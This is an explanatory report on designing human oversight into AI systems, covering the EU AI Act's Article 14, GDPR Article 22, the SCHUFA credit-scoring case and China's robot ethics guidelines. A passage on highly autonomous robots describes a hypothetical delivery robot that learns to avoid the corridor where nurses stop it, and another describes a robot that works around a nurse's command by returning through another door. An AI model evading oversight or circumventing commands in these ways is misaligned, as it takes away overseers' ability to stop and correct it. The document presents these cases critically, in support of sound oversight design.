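# Designing human oversight into AI systems: what "human-in-the-loop" and "human priority" requirements mean in practice

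## What human oversight of an AI system is

Human oversight of an AI system means the arrangements that let a person understand, monitor, overrule and stop the system to prevent or reduce harm. It is a common recommendation in ethics codes, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, meaning those in listed sensitive uses, such as credit scoring or recruitment, and those in certain regulated products. In practice, the term covers anything from a clerk who signs each decision to a manager who can withdraw the system. The protection these arrangements give people varies widely, from substantial to almost none.

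*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), concerns a refused loan in Germany that shows where a person can be involved in a decision based on a score. SCHUFA, a private company, supplies lenders with scores that estimate how likely a person is to do something, such as repay a loan, based on how similar people have behaved. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held and asked it to erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the actual decisions.

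Before any application arrived, someone at the lender could have decided whether a low score should trigger an automatic refusal or a closer look at the file. While OQ's application was pending, a loan officer could have asked her about the disputed entries and approved the loan despite the score. After the refusal, she could only challenge it. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect people significantly. Where it allows such decisions because of a contract or the person's consent, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the outcome. The EU's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023), which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a more specific right in consumer credit. Under its Article 18(8), which Lawplayer reproduces, a borrower can ask the lender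 to explain an automated assessment clearly and to review it.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

*Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019 by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, is the source of the usual terms for these possibilities. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it, so a loan refusal waits until an officer signs it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. Refusals go out automatically, but an officer who notices something odd can recall one or halt the rest. With a human in command, people decide whether, when and for what to use the system, without following each decision. A bank's directors might allow scoring for small consumer loans and forbid it for mortgages.

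The expert group worded this more loosely. It described the in-the-loop mode as a capability to intervene in every decision cycle, which it thought was in many cases neither possible nor desirable. It counted intervention during a system's design as part of the on-the-loop mode. As a rule of thumb, it said that the less oversight a person can exercise, the more testing and the stricter governance a system needs.

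Some of the confusion comes from the history of the phrase "human in the loop", which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces to three fields that gave the human different roles. In aviation the person was there to prevent unintended harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons to authorise a grave action, and in machine learning to supply labels and corrections from which the system could learn. Someone who reads a requirement for "a human in the loop" in the machine-learning sense could believe they had met it without giving anyone the power to stop anything.

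### A necessary link or a correcting hand

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes defining human roles by what causes the decision instead of by the picture of a loop. On this account, a person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. This role is called constitutive and is compared to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, change or override them. This role is called corrective and is compared to a switch. To tell which role an organisation has built, imagine that the loan officer is away. If refusals wait for a signature, the officer's role is constitutive, and if the letters still go out, it is corrective.

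Older scales of automation treat this break as just another step. On the scale that Baum and Laux discuss, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. If nobody opens a file, it waits at level 5, but the system acts on it at level 6.

Requiring a person's approval before a system acts is not always safer than having a person monitor it. An officer who must approve every refusal, and clicks "approve" without judgment, checks nothing. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for someone who is systematically prepared for the role and in a position to monitor consciously and intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. A well-prepared person on the loop can meet that standard, while a person in the loop who approves everything without judgment does not. The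 European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly describes "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the system's decisions, rather than a procedural formality or symbolic gesture.

OQ's case concerned a formality of this sort. The lender had formally made the decision, but the German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient SCHUFA score led to refusal "in almost all cases". According to a commentary on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2023), this factual finding was the ground for treating the score itself as a decision. The CJEU held that when lenders give the score a determining role in granting credit, scoring counts as an automated individual decision, which the GDPR prohibits in principle.

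Baum and Laux go further and define oversight as a corrective role only, so a person acting as a gate is never overseeing in that role. A designer can use the distinction without accepting this stipulation, since an officer who reads each file properly before signing does reduce risk. The distinction is useful because signing and checking are separate jobs even when one person does both, and the signing can continue long after the checking has stopped. Baum and Laux accept that one person often has to hold both roles, and suggest two remedies. Someone at another level of the organisation can review patterns across many decisions, and the interface can show the officer where their judgment departs from an independent benchmark.

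A single system can also put the same person in several positions at once. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver is a gate for lane changes and a switch for routes. Emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to be either, but someone can set the brakes' sensitivity beforehand.

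### What designers settle before the overseer arrives

As in that last case, part of oversight generally happens before the system runs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates the architecture of oversight (its people, tools, rules and division of duties) from the process, in which overseers monitor the system, assess the risk, decide and intervene. During that process, overseers can work only with what the architecture provides.

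The most basic choice is what the system is allowed to do. An officer can stop a wrong refusal if the system can only draft the letter, but may be too late if the system can also send it.

Oversight also depends on what the system shows the people overseeing it. The referring court in OQ's case worried about a gap in legal protection. If SCHUFA did not count as the decision-maker, it would not have to explain the score in detail, and the lender could not explain it either, because it did not have the information. Even the most careful lender could not have worked out the weights that SCHUFA kept secret. Mitchell and colleagues see the same pattern in AI agents, systems that carry out a task through a series of actions with little step-by-step instruction. Vendors and policymakers tell users to check what an agent does, but Mitchell and colleagues describe the mechanisms for doing so as "virtually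 absent".

How the system stops matters as much. A stop control that blocks new scoring but lets queued letters go out does not help the people those letters are addressed to.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four groups of psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that had graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes, a sample solution, and two exercises with 41 answers each, along with the points the system had given. Many tried to check every answer, which left less than 15 seconds for each, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants preferred approaches such as looking for errors where they knew the system was weak or concentrating on borderline grades, and they asked for interfaces that gave them more insight into how the system reached its results. The workshops were about how people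 experience the task, and did not measure how many errors people would have caught with a better interface.

In *Human-Centered AI*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman complains that people who talk of a "human in the loop" often accept control panels only grudgingly and would rather have a perfect autonomous machine. He wants designers to build in displays and explanations from the start, and to add activity logs modeled on aircraft flight recorders.

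Logs matter because people can use records of a system's operation to improve its design. Faas and colleagues distinguish oversight at design time, at run time and at inspection time, when people review what the system did. If a bank finds from its records that one group of applicants keeps winning appeals, it can change the threshold or stop using the system for those cases, but it may not be able to change the model itself. EU law distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it, and only the provider can make some repairs. Baum and Laux count limits that someone sets in advance for a particular use, and revises in light of results, as a form of on-the-loop involvement, but they count a choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life as just design.

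### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Good design still needs a person who can use it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They propose that an overseer is effective if and only if he or she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. On their account, a bank's loan officer who is given the score and a draft refusal for each application and asked to catch mistakes would need all four to be effective.

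Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The officer has it if overriding a refusal leads to a loan. If a back-office rule then restores the refusal, the officer has only what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", like a broken stop button. An option that is unpleasant to use is still a real one, so an officer who must justify an override to a manager still has causal power.

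Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would do. This knowledge need not be perfect. An officer who sees only that a score is too low cannot tell an applicant with a history of unpaid debts from one whose record contains someone else's. Showing the officer the main factors behind the score, and allowing time to phone the applicant, would help a great deal.

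Self-control means that the officer can choose any of the available courses and follow through. Exhaustion, alcohol or the job itself can take it away. Sterz and colleagues describe a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where so little happens that anyone's mind would wander. They treat that oversight as ineffective even though the person is behaving normally. An afternoon of near-identical refusals could make the officer's mind wander too.

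Fitting intentions are the hardest to see from outside. The officer must want to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to the interests of everyone concerned. A racist overseer who overrides an admissions system whenever it ranks people of colour highly clearly fails this test. Ordinary incentives also undermine fitting intentions. If the officer must file a report after each override but not after agreeing, it is easier to let a doubtful refusal stand. Sterz and colleagues also warn of role conflicts, where the person who should catch unfair outputs has another target to hit. A loan officer with a bonus for low default rates has such a conflict.

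On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility. So a bank that names an officer as overseer but withholds a working override has not made that officer morally responsible for the wrong refusals. Gaube and colleagues call the result an illusion of human control, in which people carry the responsibility without the means to prevent harm. Sterz and colleagues caution against treating their account as a test of legal liability.

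Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much of each condition is enough, since a factory robot and an admissions tool need different things. The list is therefore more useful for finding out why oversight fails than for certifying that it works. Critics question whether people can meet the conditions at all. Organisations often bring in an AI system because they expect it to decide better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Sterz and colleagues report mixed evidence. Operators caught errors in some studies, but in others they missed errors or overrode correct outputs.

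An officer who meets all four conditions in the first week may not meet them in the tenth because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This bias is most likely when the system is usually right, because it is then reasonable to attend to other work.

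## What the law asks of designers

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the EU AI Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU law that refers to one. The reference is in Article 14, which requires providers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them. Laux and Ruschemeier trace this focus on the provider to EU product safety law, which places most duties on whoever brings a product to market. Article 14 therefore covers the scoring system that a lender buys in some detail but hardly addresses how the lender's loan officers work.

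Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply to uses such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law whose final text the European Parliament (2026) adopted in June, postponed it. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, shows no amendments to the article's wording.

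Some systems will stay outside Article 14 for longer. The Act has a grace period for systems already on the market, and the Omnibus clarified who benefits from it, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. These systems are exempt until their design changes significantly, so a lender that buys a scoring system in early 2027 could still be using it years later without any Article 14 features. The Omnibus also took machinery out of the main regime altogether, moving it to a part of the Act's product list where sector law takes the lead, according to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. The machinery rules are therefore the first place for a builder of industrial robots to look for oversight duties.

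### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The Act does not define "effectively", but a good manual would hardly be enough if the officer's screen offered no way to act on its instructions.

Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. These include the risk of refusing someone a loan because of their ethnic origin, but not the lender's risk of losing money on a bad loan. The paragraph covers the intended use and any misuse the provider could reasonably foresee, such as a landlord using loan scores to choose tenants. It emphasises risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, for example on data quality and accuracy. A provider that finds its model unreliable for applicants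 with short credit histories should try to fix the model and rely on the loan officer for the remaining risk.

Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. A system that sends refusals needs more oversight than one that only drafts them. The provider can build a measure into the system, where technically feasible, such as a lock that holds each refusal until an officer has opened the file. Or it can identify a measure for the deployer (here, the lender) to carry out, such as having officers check a sample of refusals each week. In both cases the provider must work out the measure before the sale, so a contract that only makes the customer "responsible for oversight" is not enough. But the paragraph allows "either one or both" kinds of measure, so a provider can leave most of the work to the lender. Under paragraph 3 of *Article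 26*, the lender remains free to organise its own staff and resources for the task.

Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the system must give its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate". Most of a designer's work comes from this list.

### Five abilities and how to check for them

AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, gives concrete suggestions in a guide based on a pilot scheme with companies. The guide is not binding, and AESIA will update it to reflect the Omnibus. The guide uses two invented examples, a system that proposes aid payments to families and an insulin pump whose doses a doctor approves.

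The table below matches the five abilities to features of a loan-scoring system that an assessor could look for. The forced-error mode and the explanation of what would have changed the result come from AESIA. Article 14 does not require any of these specific features, and a provider could choose others.

| Ability in Article 14(4) | A feature that would support it | What an assessor could do |
|---|---|---|
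| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and detect anomalies | A list of applicant types for whom the score is unreliable; an alert when refusal rates shift | Feed in a batch of unusual applications and see whether the alert appears |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | A forced-error mode that produces deliberate mistakes in a test environment | Ask how many planted errors each officer caught |
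| (c) Interpret the output correctly | The main factors behind each score, and the change that would have altered the result | Ask an officer to explain a refusal as if to the applicant |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A way to decide by hand; an override that reaches the loan account; a recall for letters already sent | Override a refusal and follow the case until the money arrives |
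| (e) Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A stop control that also holds queued letters, with a manual process to fall back on | Press stop in the middle of a batch and count the letters that still go out |

Ability (b) is the hardest to turn into a feature, because awareness is a state of mind. AESIA proposes a forced-error mode. The provider builds a function that generates some wrong outputs on purpose, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training, with data similar to what the system will process in real use. In the family aid example, the system suggests an amount that does not fit the family's income and needs, and the official should notice, mark the suggestion as wrong and enter the right range. AESIA restricts the function to test environments, since a planted error in live use could lead to a wrong decision. However, officials who know they are being tested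 will probably look harder than usual, so the results are better evidence of whether they can catch errors than of whether they usually do.

Ability (d) covers several different actions. An officer who disregards a score decides as if it did not exist, while an officer who reverses a refusal undoes a decision that may already have reached the applicant and other parts of the bank. A single "override" button may do only one of these. AESIA also recommends that the system record, for each case, both the action it proposed or took and the action the person finally chose. An assessor can then see how often officers depart from the system, and in which kinds of case.

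For ability (e), AESIA asks for a mechanism that deactivates the system immediately, whatever its level of autonomy, and a continuity plan. The Act's phrase "safe state" matters more for some products than others. Applicants wait if a loan system halts, but a patient could be in danger if an insulin pump halts without a fallback, so the pump's designer has to decide what it does after someone presses stop.

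The guide gives mixed advice on how much autonomy to allow. It repeats the European expert group's doubts about a human in the loop, but later recommends that arrangement as the usual choice for high-risk uses, even at high volumes. It does not particularly recommend a human on the loop, since harm to someone's rights can be difficult to reverse. That concern is fair for a system that sends out refusals by itself, but the guide does not address the opposite risk, that an officer who has to sign hundreds of refusals stops reading them. Under AESIA's division of work, the deployer picks the level of autonomy for its own use and the provider builds the mechanisms that each level needs.

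Article 14 itself requires a human in the loop only in paragraph 5, which covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. To keep the checks separate, the system should hide the first reviewer's verdict until the second has answered, because a reviewer who can see an earlier verdict is more likely to copy it. The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, even though these are some of the settings where a false match can do the most damage.

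### Staffing and the unfinished standard

The deployer's main duty is in Article 26(2), which requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*). This matches some of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for an effective overseer. Competence and training help provide epistemic access, and authority is close to causal power. The paragraph has no clear counterpart to fitting intentions. A lender could train an officer well, give them full power to override refusals, pay them a bonus for low default rates, and still arguably comply.

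Deployers also need evidence that they have done this. The privacy professionals' association IAPP lists oversight records among the gaps it sees in practice, with teams assuming that an organisational chart is enough. AESIA's list of documents, by contrast, says that the deployer should have a paper explaining the level of autonomy it chose and the procedure that goes with it, and that the provider's manuals should describe how to interrupt the system. *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, adds that the deployer must suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise. Someone on the lender's staff therefore needs the authority to turn the system off, even on a busy day.

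Designers still lack the technical standard that should define "effective" oversight. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, providers that follow it are presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. The current draft of prEN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework*, covers only logging. AESIA and VDE both refer readers to this draft, but their descriptions of it as also covering transparency and human oversight are out of date. CEN, one of the European standards bodies, put the draft out for comment in May 2026 and gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date.

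The draft standard prEN 18229-3 covers human oversight. DIN, the German standards body, published it in August as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments until 7 October. Its contents list is more specific than Article 14. It includes clauses on how quickly a person must react, overload, what to do when real-time intervention is technically infeasible, and limits to the risk that a provider may leave to deployers. Disregarding, overriding and reversing the system's output each have a separate clause. The draft also has a clause on testing for automation bias, while the Act requires only awareness of it.

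The draft standard's headings sort oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. Outside biometric identification, no heading covers approval of each decision before it takes effect. A provider that follows AESIA's preference for a human in the loop could therefore build a rather different product from one that starts from the draft. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), a parallel international draft, is not tied to the EU Act.

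The first edition may also be hard to correct. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to speed up the AI standards by letting them skip the usual formal vote after a positive round of comments. Comments from that round are held for the next version. The two bodies call the measure exceptional and temporary. If Part 3 takes this route, a weak clause on automation bias may be in force before anyone fixes it, even if a critic has already pointed it out.

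### Decisions that rest solely on automated processing

The GDPR already applies, and its Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The restriction depends on the decision rather than the product, so it applies whether or not the software counts as high-risk.

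*Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), from the Dutch data protection authority, quotes a warning in European data protection guidelines that a company cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". If a lender places a clerk at the end of the process, that involvement counts only if the clerk has the authority and competence to change the decision.

The SCHUFA judgment also extended Article 22 to companies that calculate credit scores, if lenders rely on the scores heavily enough. Such a company can itself be making the automated decision, even though it never refuses anyone a loan. A score provider therefore has a legal interest in how its customers use its product. It could design the product so that a low score opens a file for review, and write that use into the contract. A lender that weighs the score against income, savings and the applicant's own explanation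 is in a different position from OQ's lender, but it will need records to show that it does this. How often its officers depart from the score is useful but not conclusive evidence, since a careful officer will often agree with an accurate score.

Designers who serve EU lenders have to consider Article 14 of the AI Act and Article 22 of the GDPR separately, because complying with one does not settle the other. If a system sends loan refusals automatically while a trained officer monitors them and can recall them, this human-on-the-loop design might well satisfy the AI Act. Under the GDPR, though, each refusal that nobody looked at is still a solely automated decision, so the lender must qualify for one of Article 22's exceptions and offer the applicant human intervention afterwards. If an officer instead examines each file properly before deciding, Article 22 may not apply, but the scoring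 system is still high-risk and its provider must still meet all of Article 14.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK inherited Article 22 and then loosened it. According to Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill*, the bill dropped the rule limiting companies' solely automated decisions to the three excepted cases and allowed them as long as people can make representations, obtain human intervention and challenge the result. In a January 2025 speech, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones objected that this left individuals to enforce their rights, when companies should have to show why automation is permissible (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He also pointed out that the stricter protection would survive only for sensitive data such as race, religion and health. A decision based on someone's postcode would get the weaker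 safeguards, although a postcode can reveal a good deal about race or income.

The bill became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it, and ministers can specify when involvement counts as meaningful. In recruitment, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, considers involvement meaningful if a recruiter makes the final decision to progress or reject every candidate, including those with low scores. The ICO does not accept that managers and psychologists were meaningfully involved because they helped configure the scoring model, although the European expert group counted such design work as part of having a human on the loop.

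The same reasoning would apply to a lender whose officers read the promising applications and let the system refuse the rest, because all of that lender's refusals would be solely automated.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights thinks the safeguards are still too weak. In its report of 14 September 2026, the committee says that putting a person into the process does not by itself make human involvement meaningful, in a passage that Crick (2026) quotes in *Human rights in the loop*. According to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026), the committee was concerned about reviewers who lack the information or independence to scrutinise the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that a reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act within the time available. An informed and independent loan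 officer with ninety seconds per file would lack that practical power.

Whether a new law is needed is less clear. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the ICO told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy and data protection were not "insurmountable under the current legislation". The regulator has a point on human involvement, since its recruitment guidance already requires more than a person's presence. But guidance is easier to change than a statute and binds companies less firmly. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the government's deadline for a response has passed without any commitments.

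South Korea's approach is closer to the EU's. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies that provide "high-impact" AI, which includes loan screening, to have humans manage and supervise it. They must also manage risks, explain results and keep records. The Act has no equivalent of the five abilities in Article 14(4), so a designer who sells in both markets could reasonably build to the EU list and use that as evidence of compliance in Korea.

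### Whether a design duty can make oversight effective

Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that Article 14 assigns the duty on automation bias to the right party. The provider has to enable awareness of the bias, but the bias occurs at the deployer, where the provider may never see it. Its causes are technical, psychological and social, and a warning on the screen does little about a heavy caseload or a manager who dislikes overrides. They also expect the duty to be difficult to enforce. Proving that automation bias spoiled a decision requires knowing what an unbiased officer would have decided, and many decisions have no agreed right answer. Loan refusals are particularly difficult because nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid.

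The European Parliament had raised some of these problems before the Act existed. In an opinion that Laux and Ruschemeier quote, it warned that a human in the loop is not always a feasible corrective, and that people who work beside such systems miss chances to practise their own skills. The final recitals omit that explanation.

Laux had already argued for a different emphasis in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He argues that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or badly motivated, and that institutions should expect this, as democracies do when they limit the power of officials. According to Crick's summary, the competence, information, incentives and capacity of the organisation around the reviewer determine whether oversight is substantive or only ceremonial. For a lender, this could mean adopting measures outside the software, such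 as having officers give reasons for agreeing with the system as well as for overriding it, limiting how long anyone stays on the refusal queue, and having a separate team recheck a sample.

Other evidence supports this. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which Crick also discusses, reviewed 41 policies and argued that many rely on people to do things that research suggests they cannot do reliably. Green also worries that such policies make flawed systems look safe. If so, better screens and stop buttons could make matters worse by lending credibility to a system that nobody should use.

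The best argument for placing duties on providers is that they hold the information and the power. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that large technology companies have too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are not in the best position to identify risks. Even careful deployers cannot make up for what the provider leaves out. A lender that rotates its officers every week and rechecks every tenth refusal still will not find an error in a score if its reviewers cannot see the factors behind it. A duty on the provider also improves the system for all of its customers at once, including small lenders that would never set up a second review team.

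The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Laux and Ruschemeier would keep the provider's duty and make the deployer accountable too, and they propose that the European standards refer to current research on automation bias and on how people work with AI. Article 14 also requires less than its critics sometimes suggest. It requires that people be able to oversee the system, while Article 26 covers putting suitable people in place. Together the two articles can secure a working override and a trained officer with the authority to use it. They do much less to ensure that the officer keeps using it, and on this point Laux's case for institutional checks seems right. The draft standard on human oversight moves slightly toward his position, with clauses on testing for automation bias and on reviewing who is assigned to the task.

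## What "human priority" asks of a system

Human priority is the principle that people's safety, interests and decisions rank above an AI system's. It is one justification for the powers that Article 14 gives overseers, but it appears mostly in ethics codes and political statements, and it is hard to implement even when people agree with it. It includes three requirements: people's safety outranks efficiency, a person's command outranks the system's decision, and some roles and decisions stay with people. Designers have to treat these separately, because each calls for a different feature and a system can meet one while failing another.

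### China's guidelines for intelligent robots

The ethical guidelines on intelligent robot research and development that China's Ministry of Science and Technology released on 30 November 2026 contain all three demands. According to the technology news site IT之家, they cover robots that perceive their surroundings, make decisions and carry out tasks flexibly in changing environments. That would include a hospital robot that finds its own way to the wards, but presumably not a welding arm that repeats one movement in a cage.

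The guidelines have five principles: putting people first and improving their well-being; safety, controllability and human oversight; privacy and minimal data collection; fairness and inclusiveness; and responsibility that others can trace after a failure. The newspaper Global Times translates the central rule on control as "the principle of human primacy". It requires robots to stay under effective human supervision and authorisation at all times, and people must be able to stop them. Developers should build in ways to intervene manually and transfer control, so that people can pause, adjust or terminate the system when necessary.

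Highly autonomous robots, such as those that keep learning and adapting their behaviour, need additional safeguards. Developers should give them a dedicated oversight mechanism, define the boundary between the robot's authority and the human supervisor's, and set confirmation points where the robot must wait for a person's approval. They should also monitor how the robot's learning affects oversight. For example, a delivery robot rewarded for speed might learn to avoid a corridor where nurses often stop it, leaving fewer people in a position to press its stop button even though the button still works.

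"Human primacy" and "putting people first" sound alike in English, but the Chinese phrases differ. *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (温, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, gives them as 人类主导, roughly "led by humans", and 以人为本, roughly "taking people as the basis". The first is about who is in charge, and the second is about whose interests count. A robot that always did what was best for patients but ignored every order would put people first without being led by them.

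The guidelines are not law. Research institutions and researchers can use them as a reference, according to 谷 (2026), *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引 确保人类拥有必要干预和最终控制能力*, a report for the People's Daily. They also address the development of robots, so they do much less for a hospital that buys one than Article 26 does for a deployer in the EU. China does have binding rules on ethics review. The trial measures, *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), require organisations whose AI work touches ethically sensitive fields to set up a review committee. If those committees use the guidelines as a checklist, the guidelines will have more influence than their legal status suggests.

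Whenever an approved robot undergoes a major technical update, gains functions or autonomy, or is put to a new use, developers should reassess the risks, return to ethics review if necessary, and keep records. This suits robots that change through software releases, but it works less well for robots that learn continuously, because their behavior can change a great deal without any single major update. Developers could address this by regularly running the robot through a fixed set of test situations and treating a certain amount of departure from the approved version as a major change.

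Many of these ideas go back to the ethical norms that a Chinese government committee on AI published in September 2021. Article 3, as translated in *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, gives people the right to accept or reject AI services, and to withdraw from an interaction or end a system's operation at any time. Like the robot guidelines, it also makes humans ultimately responsible. CSET notes that the norms do not specify enforcement or penalties.

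The Chinese text, as reproduced in 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2024), uses 中止 for what people may do to a running system. The verb is closer to "suspend" than to "terminate", a distinction the translation obscures. The robot guidelines list pausing and terminating separately. The difference matters to engineers because someone who pauses a robot expects it to keep its place in the task, while someone who terminates it expects it not to restart by itself.

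### Three design rules

刘 (2026) interviewed Li Tao of Nankai University for *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线*, published in Science and Technology Daily. Li takes "putting people first" to mean that human safety comes first when it conflicts with technical efficiency. The matching design rule is to treat safety as a limit instead of one goal among several. Suppose a warehouse robot maximises *d* − *w·r*, where *d* is the number of deliveries, *r* is the risk of injuring someone and *w* is the weight the designer gives to that risk. However large *w* is, enough extra deliveries will justify a little more risk. If the robot instead maximises *d* on condition that *r* stays below a limit *R*, no number of deliveries can justify exceeding that limit.

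Someone still has to choose the risk limit *R*. A limit of zero would prevent the robot from moving at all, since any robot that moves among people can hit someone. The guidelines call for risk assessment and design in proportion to potential harm, so a robot that lifts patients should have a stricter limit than one that carries linen. People decide how much risk is acceptable before the robot starts running, and it is worth recording who they were.

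The requirement that systems follow human commands appears in Article 3 of the 2021 norms and in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which says people should have both the authority and the capacity to override AI systems. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) describes how a coalition of faith groups, labour unions, conservative media figures and others wrote the declaration in a series of workshops. For designers, the requirement means that an authorised command takes effect even when the system's own calculation favours carrying on, and that the system does not work around it afterwards. If a nurse sends the delivery robot away from a ward, it should not come back through another door to finish the delivery.

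The third demand, that some roles and decisions stay with people, is clearest in the Declaration. One of its principles is that humans should choose "how and whether" to delegate decisions to AI. It would forbid designs that let AI control weapons of mass destruction, and its preamble objects to replacing people as counsellors and caregivers, so it covers roles as well as single decisions. A designer should list the reserved decisions before building the system, then make it technically unable to take them alone. For example, if only a pharmacist may release a controlled drug, a pharmacy robot should not have the code to the cabinet. Instructing the robot not to use the code is weaker, because it relies on the robot following the instruction.

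The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, applies the same demand to the development of AI itself. On the day China released its guidelines, he called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. He proposed four guardrails. The closest to a design rule is that AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others concern openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit.

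Burnham worries that AI will soon build better AI without human direction. He was drawing on a letter from the UK's AI Security Institute, which warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Addressing this concern means reserving for humans the decision whether to train the next model, and with what powers, since a stop button on a finished product would not address it.

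### A driver and an emergency brake

Automatic emergency braking is a case where the demands conflict. UN Regulation No. 152, published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers these systems in cars and vans. The system detects a likely collision, warns the driver, and brakes if the driver does not respond. The driver can override it at any point through a "conscious action", such as steering or pushing the accelerator hard down.

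The system protects people's safety, but the regulation lets the driver's command cancel that protection. Li's ranking of safety above efficiency does not cover this conflict between safety and a command.

There are good reasons to let the driver overrule the system. The matching regulation for trucks and buses, reproduced on EUR-Lex, acknowledges that approval tests cannot include every traffic condition, and warns against so much false braking that drivers switch the system off. A driver may see that the obstacle is a drifting plastic bag, or that a lorry behind cannot stop in time. Drivers who could not overrule false alarms would be more tempted to switch the system off for good, leaving no protection when it was needed. The drawback is that a driver who misjudges the road can also cancel correct braking, endangering a pedestrian who has no say in the decision.

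### Overrides that are mistaken or malicious

Another UN rule, Regulation No. 175, covers systems that can override the driver. It deals with drivers who press the accelerator when they mean to brake, and has been in force since 23 June 2025, according to the United Nations treaty record. In Japan, older drivers are eight times more likely than other generations to make this mistake, as UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for 'pedal error'* reports. The car senses objects in front and behind and prevents the sudden acceleration. EVKX's *Pedal Misapplication Prevention* explains that the controller considers the car's speed, the gear, the pedal and the distance to the obstacle, and may cut the power the driver has asked for. The system addresses abnormal acceleration from low speed, while emergency braking generally responds to an imminent collision on the road.

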